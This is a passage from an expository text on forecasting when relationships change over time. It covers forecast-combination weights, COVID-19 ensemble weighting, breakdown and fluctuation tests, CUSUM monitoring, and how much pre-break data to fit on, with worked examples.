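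w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.5.

The best weight for model C is 0.6, which gives an MSFE of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. Both combinations are much better than model C alone, and using the best weights instead of equal ones lowers the MSFE by only 4%.

But the forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors, which depend partly on chance. If the estimated weight misses 0.6 by d, the MSFE rises by 2.5 × d². Equal weights miss it by 0.1, so estimated weights are better only if they typically miss by less than that. With normally distributed forecast errors and a 12-month window, they typically miss by about 0.13. Estimated weights need about 23 months of data to do as well as equal weights, or about 26 if the correlation between the errors also has to be estimated.

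All this assumes that each model's accuracy stays the same. The table also shows what happens if the two models' accuracies swap after the forecast origin, so that model C has an MSFE of 1.5 and model D an MSFE of 1.

| Method | Expected MSFE if accuracy stays the same | Expected MSFE if the models swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model C alone | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Exact weights for the old conditions | 0.600 | 0.700 |
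| Weights estimated from 12 months | 0.645 | 0.738 |
| Equal weights | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Even the exact weights have a higher expected MSFE than equal weights if the chance of a swap is above 25%. But estimated weights can still be worthwhile when the models differ greatly in accuracy. If model D's MSFE were 9 instead of 1.5, equal weights would give an MSFE of 2.5, and the best weights would give 0.9. With a gap that large, a rough estimate of the weights is good enough.

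### Weighting COVID-19 forecasts by recent performance

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed an unusually direct test with short windows. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them into an ensemble, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its public forecasts. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) tested whether giving more weight to teams with good recent scores improved the ensemble's one- to four-week-ahead forecasts.

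The teams submitted ranges of possible outcomes as well as central estimates. Ray and colleagues scored them with the weighted interval score, which penalizes both missing the outcome and giving needlessly wide ranges. For a forecast with only a central estimate, it equals the absolute error. They then computed each team's relative score over the previous 12 weeks, with 1 meaning as good as a baseline that projects the latest value forward. The ten best teams received weights according to

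weight of team m = exp(−θ × relative score of m) / sum of the same expression over all ten teams.

If θ is zero, all ten teams count equally. If θ is 5, a team with a relative score of 0.6 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best score over the training window. They used the weights to form either a weighted mean or a weighted median. The weighted median is the value at which the teams' weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half the total.

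The main comparison was an equally weighted median of all the teams' forecasts, which the hub had adopted in July 2020. Its earlier ensemble used the mean, which a few extreme forecasts could ruin. An April 2021 report by Ray, Brooks and colleagues gives an example from Ohio. After the state reported a batch of old deaths all at once, about a third of the teams' forecasts far exceeded any number of deaths it had ever reported. The median was hardly affected, but a weighted mean produced an unreasonable result even though it gave these forecasts little weight.

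Ray and colleagues developed their methods from late July 2020 to the end of April 2021. During that time the weighted ensembles beat the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. They then stopped changing their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 3, 2021 to March 14, 2022.

| Target | Development, July 2020 to April 2021 | New forecasts, May 2021 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
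| Deaths | Weighted median better | Weighted median better |
| Cases | Weighted median better | Weighted median worse, by about 2,387 on average |

The score is in the same units as the forecasts, so the last entry means that error was higher by an average of about 2,400 weekly cases per state-level forecast. The weighted mean was worse by about 2,005. In effect, the researchers used nine months as a validation window to choose an ensemble method. The method remained a good choice for deaths over the next ten months, but not for cases.

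For deaths, the weighted ensemble beat the equally weighted median nearly every week, and the hub made it the official method in November 2021. The weights worked because a few teams were consistently good. Ray and colleagues think the main reason is that reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. A team could use case counts to anticipate a turn in deaths, but no equally useful early signal existed for cases.

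For COVID-19 cases, the weighted ensemble did well for many months while it relied on a strong forecaster, LNQ-ens1. That forecaster stopped contributing in June 2021, and much of its weight moved to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only forecaster to predict the rapid rise at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The ensemble then increased Karlen-pypm's weight just as its forecasts were failing. Karlen-pypm kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score.

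Much the same happened in January 2022, when a forecaster that had caught the start of the Omicron wave overshot near the peak. Some delay is unavoidable with this kind of weighting, because a four-week forecast cannot be scored until four weeks have passed, and a 12-week average then takes time to reflect the result. Karlen-pypm was also among the consistently good forecasters for deaths, so a good record on one target did not carry over to a closely related one.

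Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week. These weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so no method based purely on recent scores could have followed them closely.

The hub's earlier results showed a related problem. Most weeks are not turning points, so teams that extended the current trend scored well in most weeks and gained weight. As a result, the ensemble overshot the peaks. In the week of January 11, 2021, close to a national peak in cases, two forecasters held about 80% of the weight in one version of the ensemble.

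Limiting each team's weight reduced the damage. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues recalculated the past ensembles with different limits. For cases, limits of about 20% or 30% greatly improved the average score, mainly near peaks. For deaths, limits of 30% or more made little difference because usually no team had that much weight. A 10% limit, which gives the top ten teams equal weights, did worse for both. The hub adopted a 30% limit, though the researchers had chosen it using the same outcomes they used to measure the improvement.

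### The European comparison

The same weighting method did worse in Europe, where Ray and colleagues applied it to national forecasts over the same months of 2021 and 2022. It scored worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Missing forecasts probably explain part of this. About half the teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best teams overall left many countries with only a handful of forecasts to combine.

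In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues tried a gentler weighting method on forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. They made each team's weight proportional to 1 divided by its relative score, so a team scoring 0.6 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one scoring 0.9. The table shows the ensembles' average scores relative to a baseline that repeats the latest value (lower is better).

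| Target and weeks ahead | Weighted median | Equally weighted median | Weighted mean | Equally weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Cases, 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Cases, 3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Cases, 4 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Deaths, 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Deaths, 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Deaths, 3 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.17 |
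| Deaths, 4 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Weighting never improved the median and made it slightly worse at three and four weeks. It greatly improved the mean for deaths up to three weeks ahead, where the equally weighted mean had done worse than the baseline. Most of that gain probably came from giving less weight to teams with very bad forecasts, which fits the evidence that poor performance is easier to predict than the best performance. The median limited the effect of those forecasts without needing to know which teams had made them.

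### When weights based on past performance helped

In the US data, the weights helped most when the same teams kept forecasting well for a long time, as they did for deaths. Basing the weights on a longer record also seems to have helped. In an April 2021 report, Ray and colleagues compared weights based on the previous four weeks with weights based on all past forecasts, using death forecasts from June 2020 to January 2021 and case forecasts from September 2020. The full record gave the best average score for both, though the advantage was small for cases.

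The same researchers also tried choosing, each week, the ensemble method that had done best in the preceding weeks. For deaths, this still beat the equally weighted median on average, but did worse than using full-record weights throughout.

Past scores might be more useful if forecasters also considered the conditions in which each team earned them. Ray and colleagues suggest making the weights depend on whether cases are currently rising or falling, so that a team that did well in earlier upswings would gain weight when a new one begins. In *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, Zhu and Timmermann show that, in general, whether switching forecasts based on such signals improves accuracy depends partly on how strongly the signals indicate which forecast is currently best. Estimating the relationship between the signals and the best forecast takes data from many similar episodes.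 Researchers working earlier on influenza had several years of data for training such weights, but the COVID-19 hub had data from only a few waves.

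## Can a test show that the recent past has stopped being a guide?

Model rankings change often enough that a forecaster would like to know when recent results have stopped being informative. The forecaster can compare a model's new errors with its earlier ones, track the performance gap between two models, or monitor a series for breaks as each new observation arrives.

### The forecast breakdown test

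Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and predicting forecast breakdowns*, define a breakdown as a situation in which a model forecasts new data significantly worse than it fitted the old data. To test for one, the forecaster:

1. fits the model to the data up to the forecast origin and calculates its average loss over that estimation window;
2. forecasts the next period and calculates the loss once the outcome is known;
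3. subtracts the average in step 1 from the loss in step 2, which gives the "surprise loss";
4. moves the origin forward, repeats these steps until there are n surprise losses, and tests whether their mean is above zero.

With L̄_t for the average loss over the estimation window, the formulas are

SL_{t+1} = L_{t+1} − L̄_t

test statistic = √n × (average of SL) / σ̂,

where σ̂ measures how much the surprise losses vary by chance. The test is one-sided, because a model that forecasts better than expected has not broken down. At the 5% level, a statistic above about 1.64 counts as a breakdown.

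Suppose the manufacturer fits a model to 48 months of sales, with an average squared error of 1.0, and uses it unchanged for a year. The squared errors in the first four months are 0.4, 3.1, 1.0 and 4.3. Subtracting 1.0 from each gives surprise losses of −0.6, 2.1, 0 and 3.3, which average 1.2. If the average is still 1.2 after 12 months and the squared errors have a standard deviation of 2, the test statistic is 1.86, and the manufacturer concludes that the model has broken down. After six months with the same average, the statistic would have been only 1.39.

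In this example σ̂ is about 2.24 rather than 2 because the manufacturer subtracts the same average loss every month, and that average is only an estimate from the estimation window. If the losses are independent and the window has m months, this multiplies the variance by 1 + n/m, which is 1.25 here. Refitting the model each month on all the data so far brings the factor down to 1, because each new loss then also enters the later averages, which cancels some of the chance error.

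A model can fail the test even when the process has not changed, because fitting k parameters to m observations makes errors smaller within the estimation window than on new data. In a linear regression with noise variance σ², the average squared error is about σ²(1 − k/m) inside the window and σ²(1 + k/m) on new data, so the expected surprise loss is about 2kσ²/m. With 48 months of data, that is 0.04σ² for one parameter and 0.42σ² for ten. A forecaster with a large model should subtract this amount from the observed surprise loss before concluding that the process has changed.

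### Breaks in parameters and breaks in performance

Giacomini and Rossi find that instabilities in the process that generates the data are the main causes of forecast breakdowns. But their test differs from a structural break test, which checks for changes in a model's parameters. Rossi's warning that breakdowns and parameter changes can each occur without the other rests on a series of small theoretical examples.

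The table uses an adapted setup in which the outcome is β times a predictor x, plus noise. One model always forecasts zero, so its expected squared error is the noise variance plus β² times the variance of x. The other model forecasts β times x, using the current β, so its only error is the noise.

| What changes | β | Variance of x | Variance of noise | MSFE, ignoring x | MSFE, using x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
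| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| β halves and x varies more | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| β falls to zero and noise doubles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only x varies more | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only noise increases | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

In the second row, a structural break test with enough data would detect the change in β, yet both models forecast as well as before. In the fourth row, β is constant, so the same test would find no break, but the error of the model that ignores x has doubled. Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecasting performance should test it rather than the parameters.

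The third row is a problem for the breakdown test as well. The model that ignores x has no surprise losses even though the model that uses x has lost its advantage, so a forecaster who monitors only the first model would miss the change. The table also understates the errors a real forecaster would make with the model that uses x, because the forecaster would need time to re-estimate β after a break.

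### Predicting a breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to US inflation forecasts from the Phillips curve, a model that predicts inflation from unemployment. They found a breakdown, meaning that the model's forecasts were significantly worse than its fit to past data had suggested.

The same framework can also be used to look ahead. The forecaster regresses past surprise losses on something known when each forecast was made:

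SL_{t+1} = a + b × x_t + error.

If x_t is the recent volatility of inflation, and the estimates are a = −0.3 and b = 0.5, a volatility of 3 gives a predicted surprise loss of −0.3 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.2. If the model's average loss in the estimation window was 1.0, the forecaster should then expect a loss of about 2.2. Adding the predicted surprise loss corrects the model's past score for present conditions.

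Giacomini and Rossi linked the Phillips-curve breakdown to inflation volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adjusted its policy to economic conditions. Volatility is the more practical warning sign because a forecaster can measure it when making the forecast. A new policy rule is harder to measure until the central bank has followed it for some time.

This is better evidence about why forecasts broke down than about how much warning a forecaster would have had. Several hundred monthly surprise losses may come from only two or three breakdowns, so many variables could correlate with the breakdowns by chance. The regression also assumes that the link between volatility and surprise losses is itself stable.

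### Following the gap between two models

To choose between two models, a forecaster needs to know whether the gap in their performance has changed. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, from *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010), tracks this gap over time. The forecaster takes the difference between the models' squared errors in each period, averages it over a rolling window, and divides each average by its standard error. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of these ratios across all windows.

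Because the forecaster looks at many windows and picks the most extreme, the threshold has to be higher than for a single test. If each window covers 30% of the evaluation period, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 3, compared with 1.96 for one test planned in advance.

Rossi uses the test to compare two models' monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar. One model uses the difference between the two countries' interest rates, and the other, a random walk, always predicts no change. Their MSFEs since 1973 are almost the same, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and standard tests find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

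Rossi's results for US share returns are similar. Most of the economic predictors she tried beat a random walk for short spells, especially in the 1950s, but in her yearly data none had a spell of beating the historical average return. A "pocket" of predictability can therefore depend on the choice of benchmark.

Averages can also hide a single forecaster's failures. The Federal Reserve and a survey of professional forecasters both predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much in later decades. These errors cancelled out over the whole period, so a standard test for systematic errors showed no sign of a problem, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.80. Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows and found systematic errors in both sets of forecasts.

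The fluctuation test is best suited to gradual changes in the gap between the models' performance. Giacomini and Rossi have another test for a single large reversal. It splits the history at every possible date and finds the split with the strongest evidence that the gap differed from zero or changed. Both tests are mainly for studying the past. Rossi centers each rolling window on the date it describes, so the result for a given month depends partly on later forecasts.

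These tests also need a lot of data. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 1, model A forecasts the long-run mean and model B forecasts the last value. After the level jumps by 2 units, model B's MSFE is lower by 3, but the monthly difference in squared errors has a standard deviation of about 4.7. If the test statistic must reach 3 to be significant, the test needs about 22 months of data from the new regime to detect the average gap.

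### When conditions predict the better model

Two models may be equally good on average because each is better in different conditions. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test whether information available at the forecast origin predicts which model will have the lower loss. A simple version regresses the next difference in losses on a current indicator:

d_{t+1} = a + b × x_t + error,

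where d is model A's loss minus model B's. If both a and b are zero, the indicator gives no reason to prefer either model. Otherwise the forecaster can calculate the expected difference from today's x_t and use model A when it is negative and model B when it is positive. Ray and colleagues' suggestion of weighting COVID-19 forecasters differently when cases are rising or falling follows the same logic.

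Suppose model A is better by 1 in calm months and worse by 1 in turbulent months, and half of all months are turbulent. The average gap is zero, so an ordinary comparison finds no difference. If the monthly gap varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 3.2, the regression needs about 40 months to have an even chance of finding the pattern at the 5% level. If only one month in ten is turbulent, it needs about 110.

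Those figures depend on the turbulent months being scattered through the history. If those months all fall in one recession, the forecaster cannot tell whether model B does better in turbulence generally or did better in that recession for some other reason.

### Monitoring for breaks as data arrive

A forecaster who applies an ordinary 5% test every month will eventually get a false alarm. Twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Standard break tests also usually leave out the last 5% to 15% of the sample, the part a forecaster most needs to check.

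*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) uses CUSUM monitoring, a method designed for repeated testing. Each period, the forecaster predicts the next value from all the data so far, scales the error by its usual size, and adds it to a running total. In a stable regime, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. After a location shift, errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero. The method raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

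The boundary limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on. In *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), Chu, Stinchcombe and White give a suitable boundary. With m observations before monitoring starts and n in total, it is

√(n × (7.78 + ln(n/m))),

which keeps that chance to about 5%.

This protection makes the alarm slow. Suppose a model forecasts the long-run mean, monitoring begins after 100 observations, and the mean shifts about ten periods later. If the shift equals one standard deviation of the noise, the running total takes about 42 periods on average to reach the boundary. With a shift twice as large, it takes about 18. The running total also drifts more slowly over time, because the new data gradually pull the estimated mean towards the new level.

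Eklund and colleagues simulated what a forecaster gains by acting on the alarm. They treated the date of the alarm as the date of the break, since the delay between the two is hard to estimate. After waiting five more periods, they gradually shifted weight from a model fitted on all the data to one fitted only on data since the alarm. In each simulated series, forecasting began at period 100, the break came at period 110 and the series ended at period 150.

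The table shows typical error relative to a forecaster who ignores breaks. The weight moved to the new model over 20 periods. For comparison, the last column shows the error of a forecaster who always uses only the latest 20 observations, without testing for breaks.

| Jump in the model's intercept | Monitoring | Latest 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| From 0 to 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
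| From 0 to 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| From −1.2 to 1.6 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

When there was no break, false alarms did no measurable harm. But monitoring hardly helped with moderate breaks and achieved less than half of the possible improvement with large ones. Detection delays explain much of this. Only 41 periods remained after the break, and with noise of standard deviation 1, a jump of 0.8 would often not be detected before the series ended.

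The results on real data were similar. Eklund and colleagues forecast 94 quarterly UK series and 97 US ones, again comparing monitoring with a model fitted on the full history. The figures below are for the version of monitoring that moved to the new model over 40 quarters.

| Series and forecast dates | Average relative error | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–99 | 0.978 | 14 series | 2 series |
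| UK, 2000–08 | 0.972 | 12 series | 1 series |
| US, 1975–86 | 1.011 | 2 series | 3 series |
| US, 1986–97 | 0.990 | 3 series | 4 series |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1 series | 0 series |

The median relative error was 1.000 in every row, so the average gains in the UK came from a minority of series. A test on the full history, which no forecaster could have run at the time, found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones. Monitoring therefore helped most where breaks were common, but even there it reduced the average error by less than 3%. Eklund and colleagues prefer methods that always give less weight to old data, without waiting for a test to detect a break.

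### Can a model's own uncertainty reveal a new regime?

Many machine-learning models estimate how uncertain each prediction is. If that uncertainty rose as soon as a regime changed, the forecaster could detect the change without waiting for bad results. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tested this idea on a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US shares by expected return over the next 20 trading days.

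Sanderink trained a second model to predict how far each share's predicted rank would be from its actual rank. It worked reasonably well for individual shares, as those with higher predicted errors had larger actual errors on average, both in the development data and in a later test period. Sanderink then averaged the predicted errors over all the shares to see whether a high average identified the days on which the whole ranking was failing.

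A good day was one on which the ranking correlated positively with actual returns. Sanderink measured each warning signal by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen good day above a randomly chosen bad one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Average uncertainty scored 0.526. An index based mainly on the ranking model's past results scored 0.721. It could use only rankings whose 20-day outcomes were complete.

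The 0.721 overstates how well the index predicts. The index and the outcomes it was scored on both came from completed rankings, whose results change slowly from day to day because the 20-day periods overlap. When Sanderink scored the index on the ranking issued the same day, whose outcome was not yet known, the score was only 0.523. The index was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a new ranking would fail, although it was good at showing that recent ones had.

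Sanderink also proves why uncertainty can fail as a warning. The uncertainty estimates are calculated from the model's inputs, such as a share's recent returns and volatility. Suppose shares with strong recent returns used to keep rising and now tend to fall. If the inputs themselves look the same as before, so does anything calculated from them. In general, the best possible accuracy in telling two equally likely regimes apart this way is at most

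1/2 × (1 + δ),

where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two regimes give to any set of inputs. If δ is zero, the forecaster can only guess, and even if it is 0.2, the accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The same bound applies to measures of the distance between old and new inputs.

In Sanderink's image experiment, average uncertainty over batches of 10,000 images scored 0.955 at identifying the batches on which the model failed when the images were visibly corrupted. The score was exactly 0.5 when only the correct labels changed. Uncertainty can therefore be a useful warning when a new regime brings unfamiliar inputs. In the share data, it also scored 0.75 at identifying bad days in the last part of the sample, but that score is based on just 84 overlapping days.

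Acting on the results-based index did not improve the simulated investment returns. Sanderink's full strategy stopped trading when the index was low, which was 47% of the time, and also reduced the riskiest positions. About 80% of the days on which it traded were good, compared with 66% of all days. But its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.88, lower than the 2.73 from trading every day without these controls. Its largest loss during crises was slightly smaller, at 6.7% instead of 7.4%, but an alarm that is right more often than chance can still miss gains that exceed the losses it avoids.

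### The wait for losses from the new regime

Apart from signals in the inputs, all these methods need losses from the new regime before they can respond to it. The number needed depends on how much the loss rises, D, relative to the standard deviation of a single loss, s. For a single breakdown test at the 5% level, an even chance of detection takes roughly

n = (1.64 × s / D)²

new losses. The table applies this to a model that keeps forecasting an old mean after the level has shifted, with a noise variance of 1. It assumes ideal conditions, in which the test period starts exactly at the shift and the forecaster knows the model's old average loss precisely.

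| Shift in level | Rise in MSFE | New losses needed | Total extra squared error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 130 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

A small shift adds less error each month than a large one, but it can do more total harm because the test takes longer to detect it. Detection takes longer still if the forecaster doesn't know when to start looking and so monitors continuously. For a shift of 1 unit, crossing the monitoring boundary above takes about 42 periods, compared with 16 for the test here.

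Long forecast horizons add to the delay when the aim is to choose a new model. Forecasts issued before a shift start to miss as soon as it happens, giving evidence against the old model. But the advantage of a model that adapts appears only in forecasts issued after the shift. If the manufacturer forecasts sales 12 months ahead, it can't check the first of those forecasts until a year after the shift.

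Scoring forecasts on partial outcomes can reveal a break sooner. Sanderink also scored the share rankings on the first five days of returns instead of all 20, and monitored those scores with a running total like the one Eklund and colleagues used. When this method detected a break, its alarm typically came 25 trading days before the one from a slow-moving average of completed results.

The regressions for predicting surprise losses and performance gaps can give a warning before any new losses arrive, but only because the forecaster has already seen losses in similar conditions. In a first pandemic or under a new kind of monetary policy, there may be no such losses to learn from.

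## How much history should a model be fitted on after a break?

A forecaster who has detected a break, or strongly suspects one, still has to decide which data to fit the next model on. Soon after a break, there are few post-break observations, and a model fitted only on those may forecast badly because its parameter estimates are mostly noise. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that adding some pre-break data often improves the forecasts, even though those data are misleading about the new regime.

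### The trade-off for a mean

Suppose a series is a constant level plus independent noise with variance s². The level shifted by d, and m observations have arrived since. The forecaster averages the latest N observations and uses the result to forecast the next value. Old observations make up a share 1 − m/N of that average, and each is off by d, so together they pull the forecast away from the new level by d(1 − m/N). The noise in the average has a variance of s²/N. On top of the unavoidable noise in the next value, the forecast therefore has an expected squared error of

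added error = d²(1 − m/N)² + s²/N.

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as the window reaches further back. The second is the variance, which shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

best N = m / (1 − s²/(2md²)), if 2md² is larger than s².

If 2md² is no larger than s², the added error keeps falling as N grows, and the forecaster should use all the data. Otherwise old data should make up a share s²/(2md²) of the window.

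The table applies this to a history of 100 observations, ten of them from after the shift, with a noise variance of 1.

| Size of shift | Best window | Added error with the best window | With the 10 new observations only | With all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All 100 | 0.042 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | About 22 | 0.072 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 12 or 13 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.820 |

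After a shift of 0.3, even a forecaster who ignores the break does better than one who discards all the data from before it. After a shift of 1, only one pre-break observation is worth keeping, and keeping it makes little difference to the forecast.

The gains are smaller relative to the total forecast error. With a shift of 0.3, the best window lowers the MSFE from 1.100 to 1.072, about 2.5%. But this example estimates only one parameter, the mean. In a regression, the variance term grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, so models with many predictors have more to gain from old data.

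Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, when few new observations are available, and when the old data were less noisy than the new. If the noise increased but the level stayed the same, the forecaster should fit the model on the whole history but estimate the size of future errors only from data after the break. These results assume that no further break occurs in the forecast period.

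### Breaks too small to measure

To use the formula, the forecaster must know when the break happened and how large it was. The size of the break is hardest to estimate when old data would help most. If the old level is well known, the t-statistic for the shift is about t = d√m/s. Old data should then make up a share 1/(2t²) of the best window, which reduces the added error by a fraction 1/(4t²). At t = 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance, the reduction is only about 6%. Larger reductions require t near 1, where the forecaster can't distinguish the shift from chance.

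Pesaran and Timmermann tested several ways around this problem on simulated series. One estimates the date of the break and fits only on later data. A "trade-off" method also estimates the break's size and calculates how much old data to add. Two others need no estimate of the break at all:

- **Cross-validation** holds back the last 25 of 100 observations. For each possible starting date, it forecasts every held-back observation from the data between that date and the observation. It then keeps the starting date with the lowest MSFE.
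- **Pooling** makes one forecast from each possible starting date and averages them with equal weights.

In the simulations, each value depended on the previous one and on a predictor. The predictor's coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 in a small break and from 1 to 2 in a large one. The table gives each method's MSFE relative to that of a model fitted on all the data, averaged over 5,000 series.

| Method | No break | Small break after period 75 | Large break after period 50 | Large break after period 75 |
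|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, true date known | – | 0.750 | 0.478 | 0.369 |
| New data only, date estimated | 1.017 | 0.863 | 0.487 | 0.400 |
| Trade-off, date and size estimated | 1.017 | 0.876 | 0.498 | 0.429 |
| Cross-validation | 1.032 | 0.828 | 0.493 | 0.559 |
| Pooling | 1.030 | 0.791 | 0.546 | 0.563 |

The trade-off method comes closest to the theory, but it did slightly worse than discarding the old data because errors in the estimated date and size of the break cancelled out its advantage. Estimating the date worked well after a large break, while pooling did best after a small one, among the methods a real forecaster could use.

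Cross-validation chooses the estimation window by its performance on a recent validation window, so any problems with the validation window affect the choice. With the break after period 75, all 25 held-back observations come from the new regime. The method also needs at least ten earlier observations to fit on, so no candidate window can start after period 65, and every candidate includes data from the old regime. After the large break, it chose windows averaging about 45 observations, although only 25 came from the new regime. Holding back fewer observations would allow later starting dates but make the comparison noisier.

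### Weighting old data instead of cutting them off

A window gives every observation a weight of one or zero. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) write the common methods as one weighted regression in which only the weights differ, and many patterns of partial weights are possible.

Averaging forecasts from many estimation windows is one way to give observations gradually less weight as they age, because the newest observations are in every window and the oldest are only in the longest. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, prove that after a single shift in the mean, this average always has less bias than a forecast from the full window. It may have more variance, so it is less accurate than the full-window forecast when there was no break or only a very small one.

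Exponential weighting reduces each observation's weight by a fixed percentage per period. At 5%, an observation has about 60% of the newest one's weight after ten periods and 8% after fifty. The weighted mean is then about as noisy as a simple average of 39 observations. At 20%, it is as noisy as a simple average of nine.

If the date and size of the break are known, the forecaster can do better than with any window. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived the optimal weights, which Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022) set out in *Forecasting under Structural Breaks Using Improved Weighted Estimation*. All observations from before the break get one weight and all those from after it get another. For a mean, with n old observations, the ratio of the old weight to the new is

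1 / (q² + n × d²/s²),

where s² is the noise variance after the break and q is the old standard deviation of the noise divided by the new one.

With 90 old observations, a shift of 0.3 and constant noise, the optimal weight on each old observation is about 11% of the weight on a new one. The old data then carry about half the total weight, similar to their share in the best window, which has 22 observations. That window includes only 12 old observations. The optimal weights spread the old data's share over all 90, which gives a much less noisy estimate with about the same bias.

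The next table extends the earlier example to these methods and shows the added error when ten of the 100 observations come from after the shift. The average over windows uses every window from the latest five observations to all 100.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single window | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
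| Optimal weights | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.091 |
| Average over windows | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.141 | 0.511 |
| Exponential weights, 5% | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.382 |
| Exponential weights, 20% | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.123 |

The methods in the first two rows require knowing the date and size of the shift. The others don't, yet for small shifts two of them beat the best single window. After a shift of 1, averaging over windows adds about five times as much error as discarding the old data, but still much less than weighting all 100 observations equally.

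Pesaran and Pick also compared averaging with the usual practice of estimating the break date and fitting only on the data after it. They simulated series of 100 observations, of which the last 5, 10 or 20 came after the break. For shifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations of the noise, averaging lowered the MSFE by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance. For a shift of one standard deviation, estimating the date was better.

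On real data the choice mattered less. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 equity index futures, in samples ending in November 2008. Averaging over windows had a typical error about 3% lower than fitting on data since the last estimated break, a statistically significant improvement for 40% to 45% of the series. But a full-history mean, rolling windows of 85 and 156 weeks, and exponential weights all did almost as well as averaging. The only methods that did clearly worse were estimating break dates and using just the latest 15 weeks.

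### Letting the data choose the weights

The best rate of decline for exponential weights depends on the size and timing of the breaks, which the forecaster doesn't know. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013) therefore choose it by cross-validation. They forecast past observations from earlier data at several rates and keep the rate that did best. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) note in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* that the method was developed for models without predictors.

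Lee and colleagues choose the weight on old data in a similar way. They estimate the break date, leave out each later observation in turn, and predict it from the remaining data, trying different weights on the old data. They don't need to estimate the break's size. In their simulations, the method beat fitting on new data alone, by the most for small and medium breaks and for models with many predictors. After large breaks, it gave the old data almost no weight. But soon after a break, the method has very few new observations to test on.

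### The disagreement over rolling windows

Many economists avoid these choices by always fitting on a fixed number of recent observations, such as those from the last ten years. Researchers disagree sharply about whether this is a good idea.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, an early version of the paper on conditional tests, argue that forecasters should use estimators with a limited memory. They reason that laws, technology and the way agencies measure the economy keep changing, so the relationships that matter for forecasting are probably a little different from last year's and very different from those of 20 years ago. They also argue that forecasters should treat the length of the window as part of the forecasting method being tested.

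This argument is based on how economies work, not on a test of rolling windows against longer histories. They also have a technical reason for their preference. As Zhu and Timmermann (2020) explain in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, the conditional test assumes that forecasters estimate their models on a rolling window of fixed width. That makes the window useful for testing, but it doesn't show that the window improves forecasts.

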